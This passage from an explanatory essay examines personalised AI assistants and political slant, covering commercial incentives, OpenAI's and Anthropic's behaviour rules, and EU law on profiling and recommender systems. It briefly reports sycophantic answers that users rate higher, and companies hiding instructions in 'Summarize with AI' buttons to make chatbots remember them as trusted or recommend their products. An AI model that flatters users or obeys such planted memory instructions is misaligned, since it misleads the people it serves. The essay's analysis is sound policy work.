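where *S* is how well the answer suits user *u*, *D* is the diversity of its viewpoints, and *d* is a fixed minimum. The paper adds that many people don't want to be in a filter bubble, and that a system could learn this preference as well. This would help Ruth if she likes agreeable answers but also wants to know when she is wrong. It wouldn't settle Colin's request, because he has asked for one side. Someone would still have to set *d*, and that person would be doing the job that Kirk and colleagues give to the provider.

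### The incentives that shaped social media

A provider may have reasons to set the limits badly. Miranda Bogen argues this from experience in *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook*. She worked on AI policy at Meta and now runs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group. Helen Toner, who published the essay in her newsletter, introduces it with a report that Facebook identified moments when users felt worthless and sold that information to advertisers.

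Bogen argues that companies need revenue to pay for computing, and that they could use personal data to sell advertising, promote sponsored products or keep people talking for longer. Even a company without advertising has a reason to collect the data. Competing language models are fairly interchangeable, so customers can easily switch, but a chatbot with three years of information about a customer is harder to replace. The information also moves between parts of life that people used to keep apart. Someone might use one assistant for work emails, blood test results and budgeting, and later have it negotiate with a life insurer.

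Bogen's essay draws on a policy brief she co-wrote, *It's (Getting) Personal*, which found companies personalising AI with longer prompts, stored chats, extracted facts and detailed profiles of predicted behaviour. She says each method creates different risks and needs its own controls. She adds that most safety tests examine the model alone, so they miss risks that arise only when it has someone's personal information. Outside researchers may struggle to test for these risks themselves. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying personalised advertising. It said they had violated users' privacy, which the researchers disputed.

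The commercial pressure has grown since she wrote. CJR's *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) reports that OpenAI's advertising trial passed $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks. It also cites a study in *Science* in which people rated sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to use those models again. Microsoft's security researchers found 31 companies trying to influence what chatbots remember by hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons. The instructions told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend its products first.

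An incentive to please users doesn't prove that companies will act on it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or unhelpful time spent in the app. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI changed GPT-6 to flatter people less, including on free accounts. Anthropic's tool for importing memories from other assistants also makes it easier to leave a competitor. But these choices are voluntary, and a company under financial pressure could reverse them. Bogen's comparison is strongest on this point, since she says engagement still drives social media rankings despite years of research into alternatives.

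### What the companies' own rules allow

In August 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said ChatGPT should have a "fairly center-of-the-road, middle stance", but users should be able to "push it pretty far", whether they want it to be "super woke" or conservative, according to CJR. This resembles the middle and inner tiers of Kirk and colleagues' framework, in that the company sets the default and users have a wide choice.

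OpenAI's written rules are more precise about how a user may change the model's behaviour. In the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) gave every rule a level of authority. Hints, including the user's history, can override "guideline" rules, such as those on tone, but "user" rules change only when someone explicitly asks. In its 2026 account, the company places truthfulness and objectivity at the user level and says such defaults "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". An earlier edition also told the model to present perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion and not to help with targeted political manipulation, according to a list in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

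Under these rules, Colin can ask for his party's view and get it, but if ChatGPT merely remembers how he votes, it should answer him as it would anyone else. The three tiers don't make this distinction. A standing request about his party in Colin's custom instructions is harder to classify, because it is both an explicit request and a form of personalisation. In the 2025 edition, OpenAI also promised that personalisation in ChatGPT would never override a rule above the guideline level, so the two provisions seem to conflict. OpenAI encourages businesses that build on its models to keep the same promise but doesn't require it, so a partisan news app could behave differently.

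OpenAI has revised the Model Spec more than once since then, most recently on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganises the rules around five values, including honesty and human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how conversations and memories should inform the model's view of what people want. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares the new edition with an older one and judges them similar in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases.

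Anthropic takes a similar position in the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, use neutral terms and generally not volunteer opinions on divisive political issues. Businesses that build on Claude can adjust these defaults within limits. Claude should also be willing to make the best case for a view it doesn't hold, so Colin could ask it to do this for his party's position.

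Both documents describe intended behaviour. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. The shift the Princeton researchers measured, if it holds up, is a small example of the drift the company says it wants to prevent. The Model Spec also covers the model, not the whole product, so the software that decides what to remember is partly outside its scope.

### What European Union law covers

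The law in Kirk and colleagues' outer tier mainly forbids certain answers, whereas the EU rules most relevant to memory regulate the information used to produce answers. They cover the stored data *C*ᵤ and the text *c*(*u*) that the software makes from it, but barely address the slant of the answer *y*.

The GDPR already applies to an assistant's memory of an identifiable person. Article 4 defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their preferences, interests or behaviour. A stored note that Colin drives a van is personal data but may not be profiling, whereas inferring what he wants from months of chats to write a summary almost certainly is profiling. Colin can demand a copy of the note or the summary, have it corrected or, in most circumstances, have it erased. If the company relies on its own "legitimate interests" as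 the legal basis, he can also object to the profiling.

Article 22 gives people further protection from fully automated decisions, but only when those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. An automatic loan refusal would qualify, but an explanation of the driving charge normally wouldn't.

Article 9 is a bigger obstacle to political personalisation. It prohibits processing data that reveals political opinions, religious beliefs, trade union membership or health, unless an exception applies. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this includes data that reveals such characteristics only indirectly, so the ban could cover a party affiliation that software infers from someone's views on guns and abortion. The most likely exception here is explicit consent for a specified purpose, but agreeing to "memory" in general probably doesn't amount to explicit consent to a record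 of one's politics. Some of the ChatGPT memories that Dash and colleagues studied already contained data in these protected categories.

These rights let Colin remove his party from the profile. They don't entitle him to a balanced answer, and they don't prevent a one-sided one if he gives valid consent.

The Digital Services Act, also in force, deals more directly with selection. Article 38 requires very large online platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling. This applies only to services designated by the European Commission, which must have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search function is large enough to be designated, since OpenAI reported about 120 million such users for the six months to September 2025.

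It is unclear whether a chatbot's memory is part of a recommender system. The Act defines one as a system that suggests information to users or determines its order or prominence, but the definition is written for online platforms, which, unlike a private chat, spread users' content to the public. The definition of a search engine fits a chatbot better, because it covers services that search the web and return results in any format. If ChatGPT uses Colin's profile to choose or rank web pages, one can reasonably argue that Article 38 should apply to that step in a designated service. It is much less clear that the article applies to the sentences the model then writes. Switching memory off may not be enough to comply, since the model can still receive details such as the user's name and approximate location.

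The Act also requires designated services to assess and reduce systemic risks, including harm to civic discourse and elections. This duty may prove more useful because it doesn't depend on whether an individual answer counts as a recommendation, so it could cover a small slant repeated across millions of conversations.

The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative systems since February 2025, but only those that seriously distort behaviour and cause significant harm. The slant measured so far falls well short of that threshold.

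In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would add an exception to Article 9 for developing and operating AI. Companies would have to try to avoid collecting sensitive data and remove any they found. Where removal took disproportionate effort, they would have to keep the data from influencing the system's output. That exception suits sensitive data left in training sets better than a memory whose purpose is to influence answers. The Commission also consulted the public in 2025 on a Digital Fairness Act, and the consultation covered unfair personalisation. The act could eventually limit how companies use a profile as well as how they collect it.
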